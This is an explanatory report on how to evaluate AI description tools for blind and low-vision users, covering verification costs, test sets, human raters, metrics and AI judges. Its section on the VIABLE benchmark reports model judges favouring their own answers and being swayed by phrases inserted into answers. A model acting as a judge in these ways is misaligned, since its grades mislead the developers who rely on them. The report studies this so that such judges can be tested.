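Several of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees had trouble with complex layouts. The Seeing AI app read straight across the columns on a brownie box, mixing lines of the recipe with nutrition information. It also jumbled a class schedule, leaving a student to work out which professor taught which class. Users can tell that something is wrong in these cases, but they need a sighted person or a tool that handles columns better to correct it.

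Culturally unfamiliar content caused other failures. Seeing AI and Envision's app could not read one interviewee's Korean text. Seeing AI described the crowned dancer on a Cambodian T-shirt as an animal, and the owner caught the mistake only because they knew they had no animal shirts. A blind shopper holding the same shirt in a store could not have caught it that way. Be My AI called a white cane a hiking pole and did not change its answer when the user questioned it. These failures date from 2023 or earlier, but sciencenews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* lists other languages, braille and assistive devices as weak points of AI models.

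Context best helps users catch errors that are absurd. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) cites an "accordion" in a kitchen, which blind people recognised as a mistake. A description that invented a dining table would not raise the same suspicion.

Even when context raises a doubt, it may not show which statement is wrong. Adnin and Das gave participants a photograph that Be My AI described as a man with a Rottweiler guide dog. Three of them doubted the breed, one because Rottweilers are not generally guide dogs. But the researchers could see no harness or other sign that the dog was a guide dog. When one participant demanded proof, Be My AI responded that it had assumed this from the man's white cane. The description also put the cane and the leash in the wrong hands, an error that participants could not have detected from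 knowing about guide dogs.

People are least able to check an answer when they most need to. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) reports interviews with 19 blind and low-vision people, who checked outputs most easily when they already knew the subject. One used their expertise to catch a wrong measurement that the system had not flagged. People often ask about an object because it is unfamiliar, so they have less to compare the answer with.

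Users may also notice a bad answer and blame themselves. All participants in Adnin and Das's study first attributed inaccurate descriptions to poor photographs or objects that were hard to make out. Sakib and colleagues heard similar explanations about lighting and distance. These explanations are sometimes correct, but a user who assumes they are will take another picture instead of doubting the model.

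Even careful testing can miss errors. In *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) describe how a blind member of their team tested Be My AI on a radiator's control panel. He switched buttons on and off and reworded his questions to see whether the descriptions changed correctly. He didn't learn that the app had been inventing details, such as a green power button that was not lit, until he asked his partner. Sighted helpers make mistakes too. One participant said a trained Aira agent had agreed with an AI that a person's hands were on a braille book, when the object looked more like a sheet of candy buttons.

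### What a check costs

Time is the easiest burden of checking to record. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports how blind people check an AI's instructions for fixing a computer problem. Even when the instructions are correct, they carry out each step, listen to the screen reader and often go back to make sure nothing has broken.

How much privacy a user loses depends on who sees the picture. An interviewee in Alharbi and colleagues' study asked their father where to point the camera on a utility bill, so that the app would read the amount due without capturing the account number. A participant in Dey and colleagues' study had once been wary of photographing a card but now did such things more often, because "convenience kind of wins".

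Social concerns may determine whether a user asks a person for help, even when that help is free. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants hesitated to start again with a random volunteer after putting time into a conversation with an AI. One felt it would be strange to ask her phone about a drink while surrounded by people who could simply tell her. Adnin and Das found that some people trusted Be My AI's descriptions partly because they liked the independence of not having to ask someone.

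### Verification disability and compelled reliance

Elavsky and Xiong Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, argue that tools can leave users with no real choice but to trust them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Disability arises from barriers in a person's surroundings, not from the person's body. This is the social model of disability.
2. A tool that gives people no adequate way to test its output puts up such a barrier. The paper calls this "verification disability". It can affect sighted people too, such as a manager who receives a report that one model wrote from another model's summary.
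3. When a tool is mostly right, distrusting it all the time leads to worse results than trusting it all the time.
4. So users who cannot check have no reasonable alternative to trusting the tool completely. The paper calls this "compelled reliance". They then bear the harm when the tool is wrong, and it may be unclear who is accountable.

To illustrate the danger, the researchers had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 describe a chart of money lost to theft in the United States. They then had a fresh chat draw a new chart from the description, and repeated the cycle. The original chart gave wage theft as more than $19 billion, which ChatGPT changed to exactly $19.1 billion. When asked for a description for a blind reader, both models credited the data to an "Economic Policy Foundation" instead of the Economic Policy Institute, whose initials were mistyped on the original chart. The researchers call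 these observations "preliminary and provocative". They used a single chart and ran no controlled experiment, so the trials show that such errors can happen but not how often.

A chart also suits the argument well, because a user cannot read the numbers in an image by touch or smell. The second premise, that the user cannot check the output, is weaker for a can of beans, which the user can pick up, shake or scan. Evaluators have to test this premise for each statement, like any claim about verifiability.

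The interviews are evidence against the strongest version of the conclusion, that users must trust a tool completely. A participant in Sakib and colleagues' study double-checked medicine but did not care whether a can was Coke or Pepsi. Dey and colleagues' participants preferred to ask a person financial, medical and navigation questions. Tang and colleagues' participants often used only part of an answer. One asked Gemini about US strategy documents, expected about half the links to be wrong or dead, and kept the keywords for a web search. Another realised just before a packet of macaroni cheese went into the microwave that Seeing AI had misidentified it as a hot pie.

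These interview accounts show that blind people can check outputs skilfully, but measuring how often they succeed takes an experiment, because people cannot report errors they never noticed.

The third premise depends on what errors cost. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, of which 95 are right, and each right answer saves the user two minutes. Suppose also that a check catches every error, so that a wrong answer then costs only the time of the check. The table shows the minutes gained or lost:

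| What the user does | Each unnoticed error costs 10 minutes | Each unnoticed error costs 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts every answer | +140 | −2,210 |
| Checks every answer, at 3 minutes each | −110 | −110 |
| Checks every answer, at 1 minute each | +90 | +90 |
| Ignores the tool | 0 | 0 |

Trusting every output is the best policy when errors do little harm and the worst when they do serious harm. When the harm is serious, the tool is worth using if each check takes one minute, but not if it takes three, because checking then takes more time than the tool saves. Selective checking makes sense because it limits that time. A user can spend three minutes checking a medicine label and skip the check for a can of soda.

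Ignoring the tool scores zero only if the user can do without the answer. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of BLV software professionals, reports that some gave up generative AI and returned to established workarounds. Others kept using it, and one said that blind people may have to learn programming through AI or not at all, since video tutorials are much harder for them to use. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes disabled people's use of these tools as "a constant balancing act between access and risk".

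When checking is possible but difficult, users rely on the system to varying degrees. They are under the most pressure to trust it when they have no sighted person nearby, cannot afford a paid agent, or have a document too private to show. An evaluator who marks a statement "checkable with a sighted person" should therefore also record how many of the intended users could get that help in time.

Developers can reduce the pressure by making outputs easier to check as well as by reducing errors. Elavsky and Xiong Bearfield recommend older methods for charts, such as a data table or sonification, which turns data into sound. If an app had read out "10/01" as printed, the employee with the misread deadline could have questioned the date. One of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed wanted to save Be My AI's answers to compare them later. An evaluator can time the same check with and without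 such a feature.

The timing of a check matters more when software acts on its own answers. Sakib and colleagues point out that a user cannot take three photographs of an AI agent's scheduling decision, or call a volunteer to stop a message that the agent has already sent. They recommend that agents ask for explicit confirmation before doing anything irreversible. That request helps a blind user only if it includes something the user can check.

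## Choosing test images and questions from real use

A blind person who photographs a label cannot see whether it is in the picture, or whether it is blurred, cut off, upside down or hidden behind a finger, so the photograph is as hard to check as the answer. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI to describe pictures. About two-thirds of those who answered the question said that taking a good photograph was the hardest part of identifying a product, and most people needed two or three attempts. Only six were very or extremely confident that they would know what was wrong with a photograph an app had rejected.

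Test sets such as COCO use pictures from the web, and people usually look at a picture before uploading it. A high score on these sets is therefore weak evidence of how well a system handles photographs that blind people take.

### VizWiz and its unanswerable questions

One test set comes from VizWiz, an app that sent blind people's photographs to sighted helpers. Over four years, users asked 72,205 questions, each with a photograph and a spoken recording. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) started from the 48,169 questions that users had agreed to share. They removed 7,477 because the recording contained fewer than two words, and 7,319 mostly to protect people's privacy. The published set has 31,173 questions, each with ten new answers from crowd workers.

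The most common question in VizWiz is "What is this?" Some recordings started late and cut off the beginning of the question, as in "oven set to thanks?" Models trained on questions about web pictures reached at most 14.5% accuracy on VizWiz. After training on VizWiz, the best model reached 47.5%, while people scored 75%. Poor photographs were only part of the reason the earlier models did badly. Those models had also learned mostly different answers, since only 824 of the 3,000 most common answers in VizWiz were among the 3,000 most common in the older training set.

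Crowd workers could also reply that the photograph was too poor to use or that it did not show the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the ten replies were of this kind. One person asked what type of pills they had, but the photograph was too poor to use. Another asked for an expiry date that the photograph did not show.

A tester may be tempted to delete these questions because they have no right answer. Suppose two systems each answer 80% of the answerable questions correctly and get the rest wrong. One always gives an answer, and the other declines whenever the photograph does not contain one. On 1,000 questions, of which 286 are unanswerable, they compare as follows:

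| System | Accuracy on answerable questions | Accuracy on all questions | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 80% | 57% | 429 |
| Declines when the photograph has no answer | 80% | 86% | 143 |

The two systems look identical when the unanswerable questions are left out, but one gives three times as many wrong answers when they are included. In the table, a justified refusal counts as correct, which is the simplest way to score it but not the only one.

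Researchers have since added more labels to VizWiz photographs, including captions and whether each picture is blurred, badly framed or badly lit. VQA-AnswerTherapy, described in *BLaVe-CoT* (2025), marks the part of the picture each answer is based on when people's answers differ, so a tester can see whether two answers conflict or refer to different objects. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues point out that these datasets still mostly pair one image with one question. Their own recordings of people using Be My AI include whole conversations and show whether the user completed the task, but they come from only 11 people.

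VizWiz also leaves out some kinds of images where a mistake could do harm. To protect privacy, Gurari and colleagues removed prescriptions, financial statements and addressed mail. They also dropped 1,303 cluttered or poor-quality pictures that reviewers suspected might contain private details. A good score on VizWiz is therefore weak evidence that a system can read a prescription.

### How much accuracy drops

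*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 versions of CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore. Each version had to choose the right name for an object from a list. Two of the four picture sets, VizWiz and ORBIT, came from blind and low-vision people. VizWiz consists of photographs, and for ORBIT 67 people filmed 486 objects with their phones. The other two sets, COCO and Open Images, came from the web. The researchers kept the number of choices and the number of pictures per object the same across all four sets, and used 80,000 to 100,000 pictures from each.

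Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on average for the BLV pictures. The gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best version to 22.8 for the worst. Because the sets show different objects, photo quality alone cannot explain it, and the researchers looked at three causes separately:

- **Content.** When ORBIT objects appeared alone, CLIP recognised 41.8% of images of objects that assist BLV people, such as braille notetakers, and 58.9% of images of other objects. Among clutter, the figures were 25.8% and 50.9%.
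- **Image quality.** Poor lighting lowered accuracy by 23 points in ORBIT and 8 in VizWiz, after allowing for other flaws. Blur cost 11 points in ORBIT but only 1 in VizWiz.
- **Wording.** CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate when the name included an object's colour than when it included its material, although blind people often describe things by touch.

Blur affected the two sets so differently that a tester cannot subtract a fixed penalty from a score on web pictures. The results also cast doubt on CLIPScore for blind users' photographs, since CLIPScore relies on the same model.

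CLIP is an older model, and Garg and colleagues tested four later ones, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 1,859 VizWiz photographs of single products and recorded each product's type, brand and variety, because someone choosing between cans needs to know more than "beans". GPT-4.1 did best, identifying 98% of products in photographs without flaws, 75% in flawed ones, and 69% in those with several flaws. Blind people took all the photographs, so the drop does not reflect a difference between blind and sighted photographers. Rounded cans and nutrition panels also caused trouble.

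Even the 75% figure leaves out the worst photographs, because Garg and colleagues excluded any picture that at least three of five crowd workers could not recognise, as well as products they themselves could not identify. The study shows how well GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, reads poor but readable photographs, but not how often it invents a product when nobody could tell what the picture shows. A tester would need to try any newer model on both kinds of photograph.

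### Video from blind people's daily lives

Video tests cover tasks that a single photograph cannot, such as finding an escalator that the camera passed a few seconds ago. *EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,329 clips from videos that blind and visually impaired creators had posted online. The models could use only the footage up to the moment of each question. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses longer videos and adds two tasks, warning the user without being asked and guiding them through an action step by step.

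| Test set | Who filmed | Where the questions or prompts come from | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz (2018) | Blind app users | The same users | 47.5% (people: 75%) |
| EgoBlind (2025) | Blind and visually impaired video creators | Mostly GPT-4o, with human editing | GPT-4o: 59.3% (people: 87.4%) |
| VIABench (2026) | Visually impaired creators (530 videos) and sighted annotators (231) | Annotators | GPT-5: 62.9 for questions, 51.7 for guidance, 21.9 for warnings |

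The scores are not comparable across rows. VIABench's scores are average marks that include partial credit, not percentages of correct answers, and GPT-5 was also the grader.

GPT-4o drafted most of EgoBlind's questions in the role of a blind user, although Xiao and colleagues describe the questions as posed or verified by blind people. Sighted volunteers removed or edited many of the drafts. Then 111 blind volunteers rated about 1,500 questions for whether someone would really ask them, and the researchers applied what they learned from the ratings to the rest. At most about one question in six came directly from a blind person, either in the original video or during the review.

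GPT-4o scored 58.8% on EgoBlind's safety questions, while people scored 91.9%. In one clip, a user standing on a bridge asked how to get to the nearest bridge. Every model either declined to answer or gave wrong directions. About 11% of the reference answers are "I do not know". Xiao and colleagues kept these to test whether models would decline to answer.

Some answers were true but didn't help the user. When asked where the bus stop was, all the models said it was on the right side of the road, but the user needed to know that it was straight ahead. *PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt EgoBlind's reference answers to require details such as direction and distance where the task needs them. Its criteria are based on earlier research into the preferences of blind and low-vision people. AI models assessed and rewrote the answers, and four people checked the results against the videos.

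VIABench also tests whether a model notices problems with the camera. GPT-5 scored only 25.7 for warning users that something was partly blocking the view. In another example, a user asked how much time was left on a washing machine whose display was too far away to read. GPT-5 correctly asked for a closer view, but Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 25 minutes, which was wrong.

Both video sets are also limited because people filmed most of the material for an audience rather than to get an answer from an assistant, and they may have left out footage that failed completely. VIABench's step-by-step guidance videos are even further from real use because sighted people acted them out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and warn that a strong score does not guarantee that a system is ready for real use, since even a small misjudgement could endanger someone.

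### Building a test set

The mix of questions in a test can change a system's score as much as a better model can. In the GPT-4o diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 121 of 549 questions were about identifying an object and 86 were about visual features such as colour. The app correctly answered 57.9% of the object questions and 77.1% of the visual feature questions. A test meant to predict everyday accuracy should therefore match the mix of questions that the system's intended users ask.

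A sample drawn from real use may contain very few dangerous cases. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 39 of the 86 people said they mostly or almost always relied on AI alone to read medicine labels. A tester can collect extra medicine labels and report those results separately from the everyday average. The number of labels matters because a system that reads 60 out of 60 correctly could still have a true error rate of about 5%.

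**Failed photographs.** Testers should keep each person's first attempt as well as the best one, because saving only the picture that worked removes the failures the user had to deal with. Sighted reviewers can then mark whether each photograph contains the answer, so that testers can tell a misread label from an invented one.

**Small groups of cases.** Massiceti and colleagues call for results broken down by group, which would show failures that are lost in an average, such as the undetected traffic lights in the COCO example. But small groups give imprecise results. EgoBlind has 153 questions about social situations, roughly half of them in the test set. GPT-4o scored 47.2% on that half, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Reports should give the number of cases beside each score, and separate the results of blind and low-vision participants where remaining sight affects how they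 take a photograph.

**Consent and privacy.** A blind contributor may not know that a photograph of a soup can also shows a bank letter. Someone they trust should be able to go through the pictures with them before they agree to share. Removing names may not be enough to keep contributors anonymous. Gurari and colleagues warn that a postcode could identify someone when combined with a local library's list of blind members, and Morris notes that people with rare disabilities are especially easy to re-identify. Xiao and colleagues obtained consent from the person filming, but that does not cover passers-by. For prescriptions and bank statements, testers can ask blind people to photograph realistic fakes, which keeps the difficulties of taking the picture without exposing anyone's records.

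**Simulated blindness.** Morris advises against using blindfolded sighted people as testers, although they are easier to recruit. Someone who has been blind for years has skills that a newly blindfolded person lacks. The blindfolded tester may aim the camera differently and miss errors that a blind person would catch by touch or sound. Morris also cites evidence that such exercises leave people with a lower opinion of what disabled people can do. Some test sets still use simulation. According to Xiao and colleagues, sighted actors supplied both the videos and the questions for VIEW-QA, the 360-degree video set in *Video Question Answering for People with Visual Impairments* (2024).

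Imagined questions can be as misleading as imitated behaviour. Morris describes a project that asked crowd workers what they might say if they were disabled and needed a device to speak. The workers produced stereotyped requests such as "Can I have some water please?", while real users also wanted to talk about their hobbies. AI models can make the same kind of mistake. Reviewers removed questions they judged meaningless from EgoBlind, including "How do I use my white cane?"

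## Choosing who or what grades the output

Blind raters know what they needed from the system's answer but usually cannot compare it with the photograph, so they might give full marks to a clear, well-organised answer with the wrong dose in it. Sighted raters can compare the two but may misjudge what the user needed, so they might give full marks to an accurate description of the wrong part of the photograph.

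One option is to have sighted graders decide whether each statement is true, and blind and low-vision people decide whether the answer is relevant and useful. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024) used a similar division, in which the users scored their satisfaction and trust and the researchers scored accuracy. It noted that no standard had emerged for evaluating descriptions of visual content.

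The two grades need to stay separate. Suppose the graders use a scale from 1 to 5 for the bottle of 200 mg ibuprofen tablets, and the person asking wants to know the dose:

| Description | Truth (sighted graders) | Usefulness (blind raters) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose as 400 mg | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| "A bottle of tablets on a counter" | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Gives the dose as 200 mg | 5 | 5 | 5 |

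An average score makes a dangerous answer look no worse than a vague one. An evaluator can instead report the share of answers that are both true and useful, and separately the share that seem useful but are false. People are most likely to act on these false answers without realising anything is wrong.

### Where blind and sighted raters agree

Kreiss and colleagues compared the two groups in their 2022 study of image descriptions. They paired 18 pictures with the opening paragraphs of 17 Wikipedia articles, so that each picture appeared with three articles. A photograph of a church, for example, appeared with the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Crowd workers then wrote descriptions for each pairing, with no guidance on what to include.

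Fifty-nine sighted and 16 blind or low-vision (BLV) people rated descriptions on five-point scales. The sighted raters graded each description twice, first without the picture and then with it, and marked any false statements. The main analysis covers 68 descriptions, each rated by four BLV participants. Only one of the 16 reported having low vision, so the BLV ratings are mostly evidence about blind people.

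Two of the questions concerned imaginability, meaning how well the rater could picture the image from the description, and relevance, meaning whether the details mattered for the article. Both predicted the overall rating about equally well, with coefficients of 0.42 for imaginability and 0.44 for relevance. Each coefficient is the rise in the overall rating that goes with a rise in one answer when the others stay the same. This suggests that the article affected the overall rating, since otherwise imaginability alone should have been enough to predict it. The sighted ratings showed the same pattern.

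One description in the study mentions only a six-sided gazebo with a domed roof and the park around it. It works well in the article on gazebos but is useless in the article on sculpture, because it leaves out the sculpture in the foreground. A grader who saw only the picture and the description would have no reason to mark it down. All graders therefore need to know where the picture appeared or what the user asked.

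Ratings from sighted people and from blind and low-vision (BLV) people correlated on every question, which suggests that sighted people can make a reasonable first guess at usefulness if they know the context and purpose. But BLV raters tended to prefer longer descriptions, and length accounted for about 15% of the variation in their overall ratings. Sighted raters showed no such preference, and popular guidelines recommend keeping descriptions short. A sighted grader who follows those guidelines may penalise the details that blind readers value.

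A longer description is not always more informative, and *When More Words Say Less* (2026) treats length and specificity as separate qualities. The participants in the 2022 study were also reading an encyclopaedia at their own pace, whereas someone waiting at a crossing may prefer a very short description.

Other studies found larger disagreements. *Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring* (Mack, Cutrell and colleagues, 2021) studied alt text, the web image descriptions that screen readers read aloud. The people who wrote alt text and the people who used it differed considerably over what counted as high quality.

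*Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021) found that blind and sighted readers disagreed about whether chart descriptions should include interpretation. Among blind readers, 63% insisted that a description should leave out the writer's interpretations and background. One wanted "time and space to interpret the numbers for myself". Among sighted readers, 41% most valued descriptions that told a story or drew a conclusion, and only 4% explicitly wanted such material left out. A developer who had only sighted readers grade these descriptions might have added the commentary that most of the blind readers objected to.

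### Letting blind users decide what counts as missing

Omissions are difficult to grade because they involve both kinds of knowledge. A blind person knows which details matter, and a sighted person knows whether the picture shows them. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, interviewed 28 BLV people about pictures from different sources. The title comes from a participant's reaction to Facebook's automatic descriptions, which sometimes listed only a person, shoes and trees. The details people wanted depended heavily on where they found the picture:

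| Source | Details that participants wanted |
|---|---|
| News | Why the editors chose the picture, who is in it, what is happening |
| Facebook | Names, facial expressions, what people are doing |
| Online shop | Colour, sleeve length, pockets, how the garment fits the model |
| Employer's website | Whether staff look happy, how they dress, how diverse they are |
| Dating site | Hair, build, facial expression, tattoos |

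None of the participants had used a dating site, so the last row shows what they expected to want. Some also objected to content such as a stranger's opinion that a person was handsome.

In *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) asked 28 blind and low-vision people about the same five pictures in five scenarios, such as buying a gift or planning a trip, which gave 700 responses. For the same picture, participants wanted details of the objects for sale when shopping and information about the landscape when travelling. They wanted some information in every scenario, including names, the type of place and what was happening, but wanted hair colour in only one. CU Boulder (2021) reported that it may therefore be possible to work out what a description should always include, which Stangl and colleagues call a minimum viable description.

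An evaluator can turn such findings into a grading sheet. Before hearing any system's output, BLV users list the facts they would want in a given situation. Sighted annotators then record which of those facts each test picture shows, and graders mark each fact as right, wrong or missing in the output. For example, a shopper might want to know about a shirt's colour, sleeve length and pockets. If the shirt is blue with long sleeves and two pockets, the answer "a blue T-shirt with short sleeves" gets the colour right, gets the sleeve length wrong and leaves out the pockets. *CANVAS* (2026), a paper on captions for art, also favours evaluating descriptions against the content BLV users ask for rather than by their similarity to reference captions.

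Raters should also give reasons for their scores. Stangl, Morris and Gurari collected ratings in 2020 but left them out of their results because people gave the same number for different reasons. One person might choose the middle of the scale out of indifference, and another because the question seemed ethically complicated.

### An objection to sighted ground truth

In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to treating people without disabilities as the default authority on what is correct. They argue that developers of AI for blind and low-vision people often rely on sighted people's descriptions and overlook the ways blind people make sense of the world. They also criticise tests that are detached from real tasks. A blind person searching for a particular photo interprets a description as part of the search, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it.

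Sighted graders should not automatically check every description, because the person who took the photograph is sometimes better placed to judge whether it is true. When Be My AI called a white cane a hiking pole, the blind user recognised the mistake, but a sighted crowd worker who had never handled a cane might have marked the description as correct. Blind people may also know better what their own braille device is called or whether a jar is the one they bought last week. Contributors can record what they know about an object when they submit the picture. Sighted graders are still needed to check details such as a smile in a stranger's photograph or the small print on a label.

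The objection also applies to the choice of who writes the grading sheet. If sighted researchers decide which facts to count, blind raters can grade the output only on those facts.

### How well automatic scores match people's ratings

CLIPScore, which measures how well a text matches a picture, hardly agreed with the BLV ratings in the 2022 study. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Kreiss and colleagues also tried a version that takes the article into account. It adds the description's similarity to the article to its similarity to whatever the picture contributes beyond the article. The correlations with overall ratings were:

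| Raters | CLIPScore | CLIPScore with context |
|---|---|---|
| BLV participants | 0.075 | 0.201 |
| Sighted, before seeing the picture | −0.013 | 0.238 |
| Sighted, after seeing the picture | 0.139 | 0.331 |

Context helped in every group, but a correlation of 0.201 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in BLV ratings. With 68 descriptions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.4. The average CLIPScore fell from 0.73 to 0.43 when the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they were paired with the wrong pictures. CLIPScore may therefore help to find gross mismatches, but not to choose the more useful of two true descriptions.

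Another metric, SPURTS, scores only the wording of a description, so the score is the same whether or not the description matches the picture. Its scores still correlated significantly with the BLV ratings, mainly because longer descriptions scored higher on both. Agreement with blind raters is therefore not enough to validate a metric, since they could not see the pictures either.

*Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) retested CLIPScore on the same human ratings after further training. The training did not significantly improve CLIPScore's agreement with people about irrelevant details.

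ContextRef, the 2023 benchmark, contains 204 descriptions written by Wikipedia editors. Crowd workers supplied 768 sets of ratings, before and after seeing each picture. The workers were not blind or low-vision (BLV), and Kreiss and colleagues relied partly on the earlier finding that sighted and BLV people's ratings correlated. Nearly all the metrics they tested correlated at about 0.4 with the ratings people gave after seeing the picture. Metrics that measure similarity between text and picture agreed less well with the ratings people gave before seeing it. The difference came mainly from descriptions with inaccurate information, which people could not check until they saw the picture.

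The researchers then made the descriptions or their surroundings worse in ten ways and checked whether each score fell, as it should. No metric passed every test. The table gives some results for two metrics, before and after the researchers trained them on human ratings and damaged examples. The first is the version of CLIPScore that uses context. The second, Frozen, scores how likely a language model finds the wording, given the picture and the article. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the score fell:

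| Change | CLIPScore with context | After training | Frozen | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description from another picture | 100.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Article from another picture | 43.9 | 48.8 | 58.5 | 65.9 |
| Names and dates replaced | 76.2 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Whole description repeated | 65.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Frozen scored every description higher when it was repeated, although the repetition only wastes a screen reader user's time. The context-aware CLIPScore failed more than half the time when the researchers swapped in a different article, so its better correlation in 2022 did not mean it used context reliably. Training fixed some faults, but CLIPScore's correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.30.

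Scores that use human reference captions have a related problem, which Kapur and Kreiss (2024) state in their title: *Reference-based metrics are biased against blind and low-vision users' image description preferences*. One likely reason is that these scores reflect the habits of the people who write the references. The COCO caption writers, for example, were told to leave out unimportant details and names, some of which blind and low-vision readers want.

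Researchers can instead train a metric on BLV people's preferences. *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025) describes a user study in which participants did not consistently prefer descriptions refined by GPT-4o. The researchers used the results to build training data for a new metric. Such a metric still needs a separate check for accuracy, because the people who gave the preferences may not have been able to detect the errors.

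### AI models as judges

Developers increasingly ask a multimodal model to grade another model's answers. Such a judge can read long answers and look at the picture. To build VIABLE, their test of these judges, Zhao and colleagues began with 10,595 questions about video clips, each with an answer they treated as correct, known as the gold answer. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 plant one or two errors in each gold answer and leave the rest unchanged. The 12 types of error fall into four groups:

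| Group | Error types |
|---|---|
| Perception | Wrong object or attribute; wrong position; misread text or missed detail; visible evidence left out |
| Cognition | Steps missing or out of order; unsupported conclusion; contradiction |
| Action | Unsafe advice; advice too vague to follow; failure to ask for a clearer picture or more information |
| Interaction | Repetitive or irrelevant content; answer cut off |

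The researchers knew which error they had asked for in each of the more than 200,000 altered answers, so they did not need people to label them. Two team members checked a sample of 200 and found the intended error in 94.8% and an unrequested error in 6.8%, so a small part of the judges' apparent failures may be faults in the test. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, which Zhao and colleagues say can be subtler and more tangled together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both planted the errors and served as one of the seven judges, which is a further weakness, although it did not come first.

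| Result (%) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Five open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified a single planted error | 52.6 | 45.9 | 14.9–24.6 |
| Identified both of two planted errors | 20.6 | 15.0 | 1.2–3.7 |
| Preferred the gold answer to a copy with an error | 65.4 | 50.2 | 22.7–34.9 |
| Preferred its own answer to the gold answer | 94.2 | 73.3 | 14.8–87.8 |
| Gave the same verdict in three runs | 65.9 | 90.3 | 27.8–87.6 |

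The scoring in the first row is lenient in one way, because a judge could name two error types and only one had to be right. Picking two types at random would succeed 16.7% of the time. The scoring is strict in another way, because a judge that detected a problem but chose the wrong type got no credit. The third row is closer to what a tester needs when choosing between two answers. Each pair was shown in both orders, and the judge had to pick the gold answer both times. Random choices would do so for 25% of pairs, and GPT-5.4 did so for 65.4%.

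GPT-5.4 preferred its own answer to the gold answer in 94.2% of pairs. Some of its answers may have been better, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how people would have judged the same pairs. Even so, a developer should not let a model grade its own answers, because nobody can tell how much of the score reflects quality and how much reflects favouritism. GPT-5's lead on VIABench may partly reflect favouritism, because GPT-5 was also the grader.

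Some judges were also easy to sway. One open model, MiniCPM-V4.5-8B, preferred a padded answer to the shorter gold answer in 80.3% of pairs, while GPT-5.4 did so in 2.9%. When the researchers added phrases such as a request to select the faulty answer, the open models chose that answer in 33.5% to 60.4% of pairs, compared with less than 10% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repeating the test does not expose every weakness, because a judge can make the same mistake each time. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same verdict in 87.6% of cases but identified only 24.6% of single errors.

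Even the two strongest judges had particular trouble with omitted evidence, contradictions and failures to ask for a clearer picture. A blind user is also unlikely to notice an omission, or to know that the picture was too blurred for a definite answer, so sighted graders should look for both. A blind rater can spot a contradiction, though, such as a drawer described first as closed and then as open.

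### Giving a judge tools

More training did little to help. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 examples, and its accuracy on single errors in indoor scenes moved only from 23.65% to 23.90%. They had more success with a procedure called VIA-Judge-Agent, which requires no training:

1. The judge reads the answer alone and looks for repetition or a missing ending.
2. Other software detects objects in the video, estimates their distance and tracks their movement.
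3. The judge uses this evidence to check for errors of perception, cognition and action.
4. The procedure reports the two errors with the highest confidence.

GPT-5.4's accuracy on single errors rose by 2.4 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the type of video. With Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the step-by-step procedure reduced accuracy more than removing the tools did. The extra work increased the time per answer from about 13.5 seconds to between 64 and 124 seconds on the researchers' own hardware. Even with the tools, GPT-5.4 missed at least 40% of planted errors on every type of video.

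The researchers also used the judges' feedback to rewrite answers, and asked two BLV people to compare 20 pairs each. The participants preferred the version based on VIA-Judge-Agent's feedback in 27 of the 40 comparisons and the version based on ordinary feedback in seven, with six ties. They rated how clear, helpful, practical and safe the answers seemed, so the pilot is weak but encouraging evidence about usefulness. It provides no evidence about accuracy because the participants did not check the answers against the videos.

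All these judges date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The benchmark is public, so testers can run a newer model on it before using that model as a judge.

### What human graders cost

Developers often object that human studies are too small and too expensive. The 2022 study paid a total of $1,200 to its 16 BLV participants and about $360 to its 59 sighted participants. Each BLV participant received $75, usually for one and a half to two and a half hours of work, which comes to about $4.40 for each description that one person rated, including written comments. Each sighted participant received $6.15 for a shorter task. These sums leave out the researchers' time, which may be the larger expense. Recruitment is also slow, and Kreiss and colleagues note that blind people cannot use the crowd-work platforms that supply large samples of sighted raters.

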